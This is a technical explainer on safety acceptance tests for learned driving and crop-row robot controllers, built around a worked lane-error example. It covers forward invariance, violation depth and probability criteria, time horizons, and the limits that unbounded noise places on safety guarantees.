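# Safety acceptance tests for learned driving and field-robot controllers under noise and distribution shift

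## Learned controllers, safe sets and what a safety test has to decide

A learned controller is a control rule produced by training rather than derived by an engineer. It is usually a neural network, and it turns measurements into steering, throttle or motor commands. Developers use learned controllers to keep cars in their lanes, to steer field robots between crop rows and, in the most ambitious systems, to drive whole routes from camera images. A safety acceptance test is the procedure for deciding whether a controller is safe enough to go into service. It sets a constraint, such as staying within 30 cm of a line, and limits how far, how often and for how long the vehicle may break it.

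The tester normally receives a finished controller. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) start from this situation in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, where a vendor submits a neural controller to a certification authority that must judge it as it stands. Methods in which designers adjust the controller and the safety proof together until the two fit are of little use to such an authority.

### The closed loop

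At time step k the vehicle has a state x(k), the list of numbers that describes its position and motion. Sensors return a measurement y(k), which differs from the true state by the sensor noise n(k). The controller π converts the measurement into a command u(k). The vehicle then moves, and a disturbance d(k), meaning an outside push or a modelling error, adds its share:

y(k) = x(k) + n(k)

u(k) = π(y(k))

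x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

Here f is the model of the vehicle. The controller and the vehicle form the closed loop, because each command changes the state that is measured next.

Published models fill in this scheme differently, which affects what their results cover. Song and colleagues leave out both noise and disturbance, so the current state alone determines the next one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, allow a set of disturbances at each step, so one state leads to a set of possible next states. To model the steering of a road vehicle, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, use four state variables: the sideways distance from the path, the heading error, and the rate at which each changes. They treat the curvature of the road as a known input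 because the planned path fixes it in advance.

One number is enough for a running example. A car or crop-row robot has a lateral error e, its distance in metres from the centre line, with a sign for the side. Ten times a second the error changes by

e(next) = e + u + d

where u is the sideways correction that the steering achieves in one step. Near the centre the trained network behaves like u = −0.2e, which removes a fifth of the error each time. Wind, wheel slip and ruts push the vehicle by at most D = 0.05 m per step, and the limit on the error is 0.3 m.

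Without disturbance, an error of 0.2 m shrinks to 0.16 m after one step and 0.128 m after two, halving roughly every three steps. With the steering off and the push always to the same side, a vehicle that starts on the line reaches the limit after six steps and exceeds it after seven, or 0.7 seconds.

### Margin function, safe set and forward invariance

A margin function h expresses the constraint as a single number that is zero or more when the constraint holds and negative when the vehicle breaks it. In the example, h = 0.3 − |e|, so an error of 0.1 m gives a margin of 0.2, and an error of 0.35 m on either side gives −0.05. The safe set is the set of all states where h is zero or more, which in the example means errors from −0.3 m to 0.3 m.

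A vehicle inside the safe set now may leave it a moment later unless the set is forward invariant, meaning that the closed loop never leaves the set once it is inside. Song and colleagues check this over a single step. If every state in the set leads to a state in the same set after one step, the system stays in the set at every later step. If the model includes disturbances, the one-step condition must hold for every permitted value of d.

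In the example's worst case, the error is exactly 0.3 m and the vehicle gets a full push outwards. The rule u = −0.2e reduces the error by 0.06 m, the push adds 0.05 m, and the vehicle ends 0.29 m from the line. The safe set would therefore be forward invariant if the network followed that rule all the way to the limit, but the rule describes the network only near the centre. If the training data contained hardly any examples so far from the line, the network might correct by only 0.02 m at the limit, and the same push would then carry the vehicle to 0.33 m. The tester has to find out whether the network follows the rule at the limit or corrects too little, as in the second case.

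*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which reports work on an F-16 jet, distinguishes forward invariance from a weaker property, control invariance. Forward invariance means that a given controller keeps the system in the set, while control invariance requires only that some controller could keep it there. An acceptance test has to establish forward invariance. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that robotics papers often blur the two by assuming that a safe controller exists and then presenting safety as a theorem. The hard part is showing that the assumption holds for the actual vehicle, with its limits on steering and braking.

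Kim also gives a reason to be careful with one-number examples like this one. In the formula above, the command moves the vehicle sideways directly, whereas a real vehicle has inertia. For an object that approaches a wall at speed v and can decelerate by at most a, Kim notes the classical condition that a collision is avoidable only if the remaining distance is at least v²/(2a). At 0.5 m/s and 1 m/s² that makes 0.125 m. A vehicle that is still 0.1 m inside its limit and drifting outwards at that speed is in the safe set, yet it is certain to leave it. For such a vehicle the forward invariant set is smaller than the safe set, and its description has to include speed as well as position. (Kim reserves the name "safe set" for the smaller one. Song and colleagues use it, as is done here, for everything outside the forbidden states.)

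A claim about time steps covers only the sampled instants. The vehicle travels for a tenth of a second between updates, and its error may peak during that time. Song and colleagues therefore bound how far the state can move within one sampling period, and require that the invariant set, widened by that amount, still avoids every unsafe state.

### Why good average performance does not settle the matter

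Training reduces an average, which in imitation learning is typically the average difference between the network's commands and those of the expert it learns to copy, either a human driver or a slower algorithm. This average can be low even when rare errors are large. Over 10,000 steps of the example, or about 17 minutes of operation, ten steps with an error of 0.5 m add only half a millimetre to the mean, but each one breaks the constraint.

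Vu and colleagues train a network to copy model predictive control, an algorithm that plans several steps ahead and applies the first of them. They point out that two steering commands equally far from the one this algorithm would choose can have very different consequences when the vehicle is near a sharp bend or already close to a limit, so they score each command by the cost of the best recovery still possible after it.

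In closed-loop driving, a small steering error puts the vehicle in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next error may be larger. According to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), the camera-based driving model SimLingo encounters substantially shorter times to collision in a closed loop than in its training data. The riskiest situations are therefore among those it saw least often in training.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct families of control problems in which the imitator's error in execution exceeds its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the expert is smooth and the effect of any single push on the system dies away quickly. The proof uses two different systems that both fit the demonstrations. A controller that stabilises one destabilises the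 other, and the learner cannot tell which one it faces.

The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic imitators that learn from recorded data alone. The paper states that networks that output several commands at once, diffusion policies (which generate commands by a random process) and sufficiently spread-out demonstrations can be exceptions. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not predict that a given lane-keeping network will fail. But it shows that a small training error does not in general imply safe driving, so a separate test is necessary.

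### Why a neural network is harder to check than a formula

One line of arithmetic was enough to check the hand-written law u = −0.2e. Classical control theory extends this reasoning to much larger systems, but Song and colleagues note that its methods require equations that are linear, polynomial or otherwise suited to algebra. A network does not have such equations. Many networks consist of units that switch between two linear behaviours depending on their input. If 100 such units can each take either behaviour over the states of interest, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, roughly 10³⁰, and each may give a different steering law.

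Software can search such combinations cleverly, and it has become good at bounding the output of a network on its own. But safety depends on where the vehicle goes when the network's output feeds back into its input over many steps, and those bounds do not yet settle that. Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool for this closed-loop problem on 12 standard benchmark instances, none with more than 12 state variables. It produced a result on 10 of them, more than any competing tool. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type, while leading robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. So a proof is feasible for only some of the controllers that developers most want to release.

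### Noise, distribution shift and the operational design domain

Every number in the example holds only under particular conditions. The bound of 0.05 m per step may be right for a robot moving at walking pace over dry, level soil but quite wrong for a wet slope. The operational design domain lists the roads, terrain, weather and speeds for which the developer declares the system fit. Kim likewise advises authors to name the set, the domain on which the claim holds, and whether it covers continuous time or only the sampled instants.

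Noise is variation within known conditions. On the dry field, the push varies from step to step and the position reading jitters, but both stay within the range the tester allowed for. Distribution shift is a change in the conditions themselves from those of training or testing. If rain softens the soil and the largest push grows to 0.08 m, the worst case at the limit becomes 0.3 − 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.32 m. The safe set is then no longer forward invariant, even though the controller has not changed.

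Distribution shift can occur inside the operational design domain. For example, a developer may declare a robot fit for wet and dry fields after testing it only on dry ones, so the tests don't support the claim about wet fields. Using a controller outside the domain is a different fault, because no one claimed it was safe there.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured the effect of distribution shift in a driving simulator. It used 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but the second had one change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, an animal in place of a pedestrian, or a fully blocked road. The success rate of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the unchanged routes. SimLingo's rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero when a wall, usually printed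 with a picture of a road, stood across the road.

A learned planner that reads object positions directly from the simulator also fell, from 85.0% to 58.0%, so perception errors do not fully explain the drop. A rule-based planner with the same access lost less than two percentage points, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenes, so the comparison cannot show how such a planner handles unforeseen ones. They also do not claim that the figures transfer to real roads.

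Some papers divide distribution shift by its cause. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes between shift that a learned controller causes by drifting away from the expert's trajectories and shift that comes from uncertainty about the system, random noise or the starting state. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) makes the same distinction and uses a separate technique for each kind. The distinction is useful in designing an acceptance test because closed-loop trials of the finished controller already include the shift it causes, since it determines which states the vehicle visits, but include a change of soil or weather only if the tester introduces one.

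### What a pass consists of

A pass has to come with a claim, the assumptions under which it holds and the evidence for it. For the crop-row robot, the claim might be that the robot stays within 0.3 m of the centre until the end of the row from any starting error of at most 0.2 m. A full criterion adds a tolerance, a horizon and an allowed probability. The assumptions include the bound D, a bound on the sensor noise, the speed, the update rate and the exact version of the network. Developers commonly present all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

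The evidence can be a proof from a model, in which an analyst uses the vehicle equations, the network's weights and the bound D to show that no permitted sequence of disturbances takes the vehicle out of a given set. Such a proof covers infinitely many runs at once but depends on the model being right. Akinwande and colleagues stress that their tool overestimates where the vehicle can go, so a failed proof leaves open whether the vehicle can leave the set.

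Estimation from trials doesn't require equations for the network, so testers can also use it on large camera-based systems. They run the vehicle many times, in simulation or outdoors, count the violations and infer a bound on the probability of a violation under the conditions sampled. Kim warns that a system may succeed in a million trials and fail in the next. Robotics demonstrations typically rest on ten to a hundred trials.

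Protection during operation leaves the network unchanged and adds a component that intervenes. A safety filter changes a command that would take the vehicle out of a certified set, while the run-time monitors that Manganaris and colleagues describe detect an error and halt the controller so that a person can take over. The test then has to cover the network and its protection together, and the tester has to establish that the intervention comes early enough for the vehicle to recover.

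## Measuring constraint violation: depth, duration and probability

The claim that the crop-row robot stays within 0.3 m of the centre line is false as soon as one gust carries it to 0.301 m. If gusts have no firm upper limit, no controller can rule that out. A usable criterion therefore has to fix how deep an excursion may be, over what period and with what probability:

> With confidence 1−β, the probability that h falls below −ε at least once within K steps is at most p.

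As a formula, with the minimum taken over the steps k = 0, 1, …, K, the condition is

P( min h(x(k)) < −ε ) ≤ p

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, call the probability on the left the K-step exit probability. (They write γ for the tolerance.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Who should choose it | Crop-row robot |
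|---|---|---|---|
| h | Margin function | People who know what causes the harm, such as the safety engineer and the grower | 0.3 m minus the size of the error |
| ε | Greatest violation depth accepted | The same people, from the distance between the limit and the harm | 0.05 m |
| K | Number of time steps | The operator, from the length of a typical use | 600 (a one-minute row) |
| p | Largest exit probability accepted | The regulator, or whoever answers for the harm | 1% per row |
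| β | Accepted risk that the evidence misleads | The assessor | 5% |

All five have to be fixed before the test, because a developer who can set ε afterwards can pass almost any controller by choosing a value just above the worst recorded depth.

p and β are easy to confuse. With the values in the table, p allows an excursion deeper than 5 cm in one row in a hundred, and β is the 5% risk that a lucky set of trials will pass a controller whose true rate is higher. β covers only sampling luck, not a wrong vehicle model or trials on the wrong soil. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its theorem guarantees a limit on average cost, with high probability over the randomness of learning, but single runs may exceed that limit even at a higher confidence level.

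The exit probability also depends on where the run starts. Suppose the robot begins 2% of rows 0.2 m off the line, and 30% of those rows end in a violation, compared with 0.1% of the other rows. The overall rate is then about 0.7%, so the robot passes at p = 1% even though starting 0.2 m off the line is clearly dangerous. A careful tester applies the criterion to the worst permitted start, or to each group of starts separately.

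### Strict and tolerant versions

With ε = 0 the criterion is strict, and any negative value of h counts as a failure. A positive ε makes a violation of bounded depth acceptable. On the wet field, where the push grows to 0.08 m per step, the robot can leave the safe set. But if the network follows u = −0.2e that far out, its correction at 0.4 m is also 0.08 m and cancels the push. A robot that starts nearer the line never gets beyond 0.4 m, so its violation depth never exceeds 0.1 m. It fails a strict worst-case test, and it fails with ε = 0.05 m, but it passes with ε = 0.1 m. (Control theorists study this link between the size of a disturbance and the depth of the excursion as input-to-state safety.)

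A limit of 0.3 m with a tolerance of 0.05 m is mathematically the same as a strict limit of 0.35 m, but keeping the two numbers separate allows one set of trials to be checked against several requirements. A grower might accept a 10% chance of any excursion past the limit, a 1% chance of one beyond 5 cm, and a 0.01% chance of one beyond 10 cm, where the wheels reach the plants.

The tolerance has the units of h, so the same number can allow different position errors depending on how h is defined. Cosner and colleagues simulate a four-legged robot on a path 1 m wide and use h = 0.5² − y², where y is the sideways position, so both h and the tolerance are in square metres. The corresponding choice for the crop-row robot would be h = 0.3² − e². This gives the same safe set as before, but a tolerance of 0.05 now allows errors up to 0.374 m, which is 7.4 cm beyond the limit rather than 5 cm.

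### Depth, time outside and accumulated violation

The criterion depends only on the worst moment of a run. A tester could instead measure the total time that h spends below zero, or the accumulated violation, which is the shortfall summed over that time. Three excursions of the crop-row robot show how much the results of these measures can differ. For simplicity, each excursion begins and ends abruptly.

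| Excursion | Worst depth | Time outside | Accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 m from the line for 20 s | 0.01 m | 20 s | 0.2 m·s |
| 0.40 m from the line for 2 s | 0.10 m | 2 s | 0.2 m·s |
| 0.80 m from the line for 0.4 s | 0.50 m | 0.4 s | 0.2 m·s |

The three have the same accumulated violation, but the first spends fifty times as long outside the limit as the last and goes one-fiftieth as deep. The right measure depends on how the violation causes harm. A wheel crushes a plant on contact, so depth matters. If the robot carries a sprayer, the amount of chemical that lands on the neighbouring row grows with time and overlap, so accumulated violation better reflects the damage.

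Traffic researchers use the same measures with time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) lists Time Exposed TTC, which is how long TTC stays below a threshold, and Time Integrated TTC, which is the area between the threshold and the TTC curve while TTC is below the threshold.

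### What an expected-cost limit leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a reward. In its constrained form the controller must also keep a safety cost within a budget. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which limits the expected total cost of a run:

E[ c(0) + c(1) + … + c(K) ] ≤ d

Here c(k) is the cost at step k and d is the budget (in this formula only, not the disturbance).

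Like the average training error, the expected violation depth can hide severe cases. If 99 runs in 100 stay inside the limit and one goes 1 m beyond it, the expected depth is 0.01 m, the same as for a controller that exceeds the limit by 0.01 m on every run. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a depth above ε by the expected depth divided by ε. But with an expected depth of 0.01 m and ε = 0.05 m, it shows only that the probability of exceeding the limit by more than 0.05 m is at most 20%.

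Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, although a suitable cost can make the first imply the second. For example, the cost can be 1 for every step outside the set. Any run that leaves the set then has a cost of at least 1, so the exit probability cannot exceed the expected cost, and a cost limit of 0.01 keeps the exit probability to at most 1%. The reverse does not hold, because if 1% of runs leave the set and each stays out for 50 steps, the expected cost is 0.5, fifty times the limit.

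Budgets in practice are far larger. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses tasks from the simulation suite Safety-Gymnasium that allow 25 violating steps per run of up to 1,000 steps. With such a budget, the argument above shows only that the exit probability is at most 25, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The count also ignores depth, so a step 1 cm outside the safe region counts the same as a step 1 m outside.

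Tetteh and Fleming ran controllers from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, with 100 runs for each trained controller, and averaged the cost of the worst tenth of runs. This average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The result is weaker evidence against using averages than it appears, because the mean cost was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, so a check of the mean would have rejected them too. Only one algorithm on one task met the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. It also completed little of the task, earning a reward of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

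Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share of runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it in place of the expected cost. CVaR relates to the acceptance criterion because, if the average violation depth in the worst 1% of runs is at most ε, no more than 1% of runs can go deeper than ε. CVaR also penalises very deep failures, whereas the exit probability treats a 6 cm violation the same as a 1 m violation.

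A CVaR estimate over the worst 1% of runs uses only ten out of 1,000 trials. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that both CVaR estimates and violation counts become unreliable when violations are rare. This is a reason to check the exit probability first in a final test, and then report the depth of each failure individually.

### Loopholes in a probability limit

An optimiser that is allowed to fail on some share of runs can use up that share to improve performance. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports that standard controllers of this kind actively cause violations where that lowers the cost of the task. In its simplest environment, over 1,000 simulated runs, the unsafe runs had an average cost of 0.96 and the safe ones 16.38. When the optimiser counted only the performance of safe runs, the cost of the unsafe ones rose to 6.85, because failing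 no longer improved the result being optimised. A tester can check for this behaviour by comparing the failed runs with the rest. Failures that are systematically quicker or lower in cost suggest that the controller is trading safety for performance. A second tolerance for deeper violations, with a much smaller p, limits the damage.

Mestres and colleagues train controllers under the probability limit and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theory allows the limit to be exceeded by an amount that depends on bias in the training estimates, and the version on the robots did not meet all the theory's assumptions. A controller trained to respect p therefore still has to pass the test for p.

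A robot that stays parked satisfies every version of the criterion, so an acceptance test also needs to require a minimum amount of work, measured for example in rows completed per hour. Tetteh and Fleming report reward alongside cost for the same reason.

### When a tolerance is defensible

A tolerance makes sense where the limit is set some distance short of the point where harm occurs. If the plants begin 0.4 m from the centre line, a limit of 0.3 m is a soft margin, and an excursion to 0.35 m uses up half the reserve without damaging any plants. Many lane margins on roads are similar, as long as the adjoining strip is empty. If a cyclist may be riding there, the same 5 cm excursion reduces the cyclist's safety distance.

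Contact with a person is different because there is no safety margin beyond the limit. Depth is also a poor guide to the injury. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² but starts braking s metres too late hits the person at √(2 × 5 × s) m/s, whatever its initial speed. Braking ten centimetres too late means an impact at 1 m/s, and one metre too late means 3.2 m/s, or about 11 km/h. A small tolerance in distance can therefore allow a substantial impact speed. For contact with people, ε should be zero, with an extra margin in h and a far smaller p than for a lane line.

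Regulators accept some collisions. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/00* (2021), which reproduces UN Regulation No. 152 on automatic emergency braking, requires a system that avoids a collision or reduces its severity. The UN text covers collisions with both cars and pedestrians. The rule states that the required performance "cannot be achieved in all conditions". Such a system is meant to act when the driver fails to respond to a warning, so a slower impact is better than what would have happened without it. This argument does not apply to a learned controller that does the driving itself, because the controller may have caused the conflict.

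### Training for violations of bounded size

Some developers build the tolerance into the training. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023) note that other training methods with safety guarantees need dense data near the edge of the safe set, which is hard to collect. Their method does not need this data, and where it cannot rule out a violation, it calculates a bound on the violation's size.

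The robot has a polygonal outline and moves among fixed obstacles on a known map. A network first learns to imitate safe example routes. The algorithm then divides the robot's positions and orientations into box-shaped cells, and for each cell it calculates a larger box that is certain to contain every state the robot can reach in one step. If the larger box overlaps forbidden space, the algorithm splits the cell to tighten the bound and adds any remaining overlap to the training loss as a penalty. Training and recalculation then alternate. Because each cell has its own bound, the designer can see where on the map a violation is possible and how large it can be.

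An earlier version, *Failing with Grace* (2021), gives the full results for a simulated rectangular robot in two rooms joined by a corridor. After 50 rounds, the volume of reachable states outside the safe set had fallen by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9% for three networks. The number of cells with a possible violation fell much less, by 31.6%, 15.3% and 9.5%, so most of the remaining violations became smaller. The training loss rose by between 5.6% and 7.4% because safety took priority over imitation. The larger network design with the finer cells gave the best result, but the experiment also varied the penalty weight, so it does not isolate the cause.

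The method has clear limits as an acceptance test. Its bounds cover a single step, and Vlantis and colleagues leave longer runs to future work. They assume the robot's motion is known exactly and free of noise. The algorithm discards cells that still exceed the threshold at the smallest permitted size, so the bound holds only when the robot starts in one of the remaining cells. It also measures overlap as an area or volume. The experiments used a threshold of 0.01. If the unit is square metres, that could be a strip 1 m long and 1 cm deep or a corner 10 cm by 10 cm. A tester with a tolerance in centimetres would have to convert between depth and area or volume.

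### Choosing h for cars

The simplest margin for a car is clearance, the distance to the nearest object minus a required distance. Clearance does not depend on speed, so the same 5 m is ample in a car park but far too little on a motorway.

Time to collision takes speed into account. The Australian rule defines it as the distance ahead divided by the relative speed, so a 20 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives 2 seconds. The margin is this time minus a threshold, so the tolerance is in seconds. But a fixed threshold suits only a narrow range of speeds. A car braking at 5 m/s², the rule's minimum braking demand, needs a time to collision of v/(2 × 5) seconds to stop before a stationary obstacle, which is 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h but only 0.3 seconds at 10 km/h. Time to collision is also infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, even if they are 1 m apart.

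Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, judge time to collision a reliable indicator when one car follows another. At intersections, the usual calculation mostly returns infinity because it treats each vehicle as a moving point and predicts a collision only if both points reach the same place at the same instant. Using the vehicles' real outlines and predicting several possible paths for each both help, but Westhofen and colleagues still advise against relying on this measure alone in cities.

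Impact speed measures how severe a collision is, which the other two measures leave out. Euro NCAP's *AEB C2C Test Protocol* (2017), from the European consumer crash-test programme, records both the speed at which the test car hits the target and its speed relative to the target. If h is minus the relative impact speed, ε is the highest relative impact speed that the test accepts. This margin is zero for every run without contact, so it cannot distinguish a near miss from a wide pass. Other measures combine severity with closeness to a collision. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one, the Crash Index Function, which adds the severity of a possible collision to a measure based on time to collision.

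### Choosing h for field robots

A field robot usually needs several margins, including the row offset in the running example. For tilt, h is the largest permitted angle minus the current angle, and any tolerance must stop well below the tipping angle because a robot on its side does not recover. For an exclusion zone, such as a ditch or a footpath, h is the distance from the zone to the nearest part of the robot, and is negative if any part is inside. Measuring from the robot's centre would miss the effect of rotation, which moves the far ends most. If a spray boom reaches 2 m from the centre, turning the robot 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) about its centre moves the boom's tip by 10 cm.

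Each margin should keep its own tolerance and violation probability, because adding metres to degrees is meaningless. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) likewise uses a separate budget and allowed violation probability for each safety cost. The sum of the probabilities is an upper bound on the chance of violating any constraint. For example, if three constraints each have a 0.1% chance of being violated, the chance that the robot breaks at least one is at most 0.3%.

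### Errors in measuring h

The tester has to compute h from the true state, not from the controller's own estimate. If a slightly misaligned camera places the centre line 10 cm too far to the left, the robot follows the wrong line and logs an error of zero. The tester can detect the offset with an independent reference, such as a surveyed line and a precise satellite receiver.

The reference also has an error, which the tester subtracts from h. If the reference is accurate to 2 cm, a measured margin of 3 cm counts as 1 cm.

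The vehicle also moves between samples. If its sideways speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s and the samples are 0.1 s apart, it can drift outwards for half the interval and return in the other half, reaching 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 m beyond two identical readings. If the readings differ by Δ metres, the vehicle can go at most (0.05 − Δ)/2 metres beyond the larger one. Sampling at 100 Hz reduces the worst case to 2.5 mm.

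For the crop-row robot, these allowances use up most of the tolerance. The true error may reach 0.35 m. Subtracting 2 cm for the reference and 2.5 cm for the gaps between samples leaves 0.305 m as the largest recorded error that passes, or 0.255 m under the strict criterion.

This subtraction assumes that the reference error has a firm bound. If the reference produces a wild reading once in a thousand samples, a row of 600 samples has about a 45% chance of containing at least one, provided the faults are independent. One false reading can set the worst depth for a run but would hardly change the time outside. The rule for deleting outliers has to be set before the test, because testers who choose which ones to delete after seeing the results may delete real violations as well. Euro NCAP, for example, specifies in advance how to identify the moment automatic braking begins. The tester finds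 the last point where the filtered acceleration is below −1 m/s², then goes back to where it first crossed −0.3 m/s².

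## What the time horizon of a safety claim means

The example criterion allows the crop-row robot to exceed its limit by more than 5 cm in 1% of one-minute rows. If each row carries the full 1% risk, the chance of at least one such excursion in an hour of sixty rows is 45%. The same risk is about one in 60,000 per step. Because all three figures describe the same robot, a probability given without a time horizon is of very little use for judging safety.

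### Four claims that sound alike

**Safe at the next step** means that, from the current state, the next disturbance is unlikely to push the vehicle past the safety limit. Many controllers check only this while they run. Cosner and colleagues note that a probability bound imposed one step at a time gives only a one-step guarantee.

"Safe over K steps" gives one probability of staying safe for all K steps, so its meaning depends on what K covers. The horizon can be the short window over which a controller predicts or the long period over which a robot carries out a plan (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*). For a planner that predicts two seconds ahead at ten steps per second, K = 20. Each step brings a new claim about the next two seconds, but no claim covers the whole crop row.

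**Safe over a mission** means safe until some event, such as reaching the end of the row or a destination. Mud may stretch a 600-step row to 900 steps, so the tester has to set K to the longest mission permitted. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) distinguishes between looking ahead over a fixed-length window that moves with the vehicle and looking ahead over the time remaining in the mission. With a moving one-minute window, a robot can have at most a 1% chance of violation in the next minute at every moment and still have a 45% chance of at least one violation over an hour. Applying the 1% limit to the full hour from the start keeps the chance of any violation in that hour to at most 1%.

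**Safe for ever** has no end point. Forward invariance is the version of this claim that holds with certainty.

### How risk accumulates

Let q be the conditional risk per step, meaning the probability of leaving the safe set at the next step given that the vehicle has stayed inside so far. If q is the same at every step, the probability of at least one exit within K steps is

1 − (1 − q)^K

which is close to K × q while that product is small. With q equal to one in a million and ten steps a second, the risk grows as follows.

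| Period | Steps | Probability of at least one exit |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute row | 600 | 0.06% |
| One hour | 36,000 | 3.5% |
| Eight-hour day | 288,000 | 25% |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 97% |

The steps do not have to be independent, because q is already conditional on the past. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, prove that if the one-step risk is at most q from every state in the safe set, the vehicle stays inside for K steps with probability at least (1 − q)^K. The total risk is therefore at most p if q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/K). For 1% per hour, this limit on q is about 2.8 in ten million.

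The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. In their simulation of a four-legged robot in a corridor, with q = 0.1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed chance of staying inside is only 12%. Confidence also falls. When they estimated the one-step risk from samples, with 99% confidence at each step, the confidence for all 20 steps together was only 80%.

In 400 simulated runs per method, the robot's share of unsafe runs was well below the 88% that the guarantee permitted, partly because the guarantee rests on a condition checked state by state and ignores the rest of the trajectory. A vehicle near the middle of its corridor runs a much smaller risk at the next step than one at the edge. Multiplying a worst-case step risk is therefore safe but often overestimates the total risk, and methods that bound the probability over all K steps at once can give tighter bounds.

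*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) describes a tradeoff in choosing a controller's time horizon. A controller that accounts only for the next instant may let risk build up, while a longer horizon requires more computation and slows the reaction. The paper proposes a controller that acts on the present step while keeping the long-term probability of safety from falling.

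### When "for ever" is possible

If the network follows u = −0.2e throughout, the safe set is forward invariant on the dry field, so a robot that starts in the set stays safe forever. A robot that starts within 0.25 m of the line also stays within 0.25 m, because at that distance the correction exactly cancels the worst push of 0.05 m.

A bound on the push does not by itself guarantee that the robot will always stay within 0.3 m of the line. On the wet field, where the push can reach 0.08 m, seven almost full pushes in a row to the same side move the robot from the line to nearly 0.32 m away. If the pushes are independent and every size up to 0.08 m can occur, such a run will eventually happen, so the chance of staying within 0.3 m forever is zero. If a tolerance of 0.1 m is added to the limit, the chance is 100%, because the error never exceeds 0.4 m.

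Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove the general rule behind these two cases in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They consider a vehicle with a known, continuous model and a bounded safe set. The pushes on it are independent, come from a known bounded range, and can land near any value in that range. Under these conditions, there is a starting state from which the vehicle has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a set that no permitted push can force the vehicle to leave.

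This reduces a claim about all future time to one about a finite number of steps. The analyst computes a robust invariant set, then only has to show that the vehicle reaches it within some number of steps without breaking the constraint on the way. If a robot turning into a row safely gets within 0.25 m of the dry line in 99.9% of turns, it stays safe forever with a probability of at least 99.9%. Wu and colleagues certify the approach to the set from a finite sample of pushes, without knowing their distribution, so their result comes with a confidence level. Computing the invariant set requires no sample, but it relies on the model and the range of the pushes, so an error in either undermines the claim.

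### Why noise without a limit rules it out

Engineers often model disturbances with a Gaussian (normal) distribution, in which very large disturbances are very rare but any size is possible. If such noise is added to the next state, no controller can keep the vehicle in a bounded set forever.

The proof in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the state has to stay within a distance B of zero and that the controller never aims for a point outside that distance. A push larger than 2B then carries the state out from anywhere in the set. Under Gaussian noise, such a push has some probability r above zero at every step, so the chance of surviving K steps is at most (1 − r)^K, which shrinks to zero as K grows.

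*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the state is a single number that must stay between −1 and 1. At each step, the controller chooses the next state freely, and then normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is added. The best choice is always zero, but even then the noise pushes the state outside the limits with a probability of about 32% at each step, so the chance of staying within them for ten steps is about 2%.

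The same theorem also applies to much safer systems. Suppose the crop-row robot faced Gaussian pushes with a standard deviation of 0.05 m and could cancel its whole error at every step. Only a push of more than six standard deviations would then take it past the 0.3 m limit, and such a push would occur about once in 14,000 hours. Failure is still certain eventually, but the theorem does not give the failure rate, so the tester has to compute it for the actual controller.

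*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves a 2021 theorem guaranteeing safety for all time, with probability one, in continuous time under continuous random noise. The counterexample is a point that moves at random with no control. It satisfies the theorem's condition for staying above zero, yet it drops below zero. The original proof moved from one time interval to the next without checking that the intervals covered all of time.

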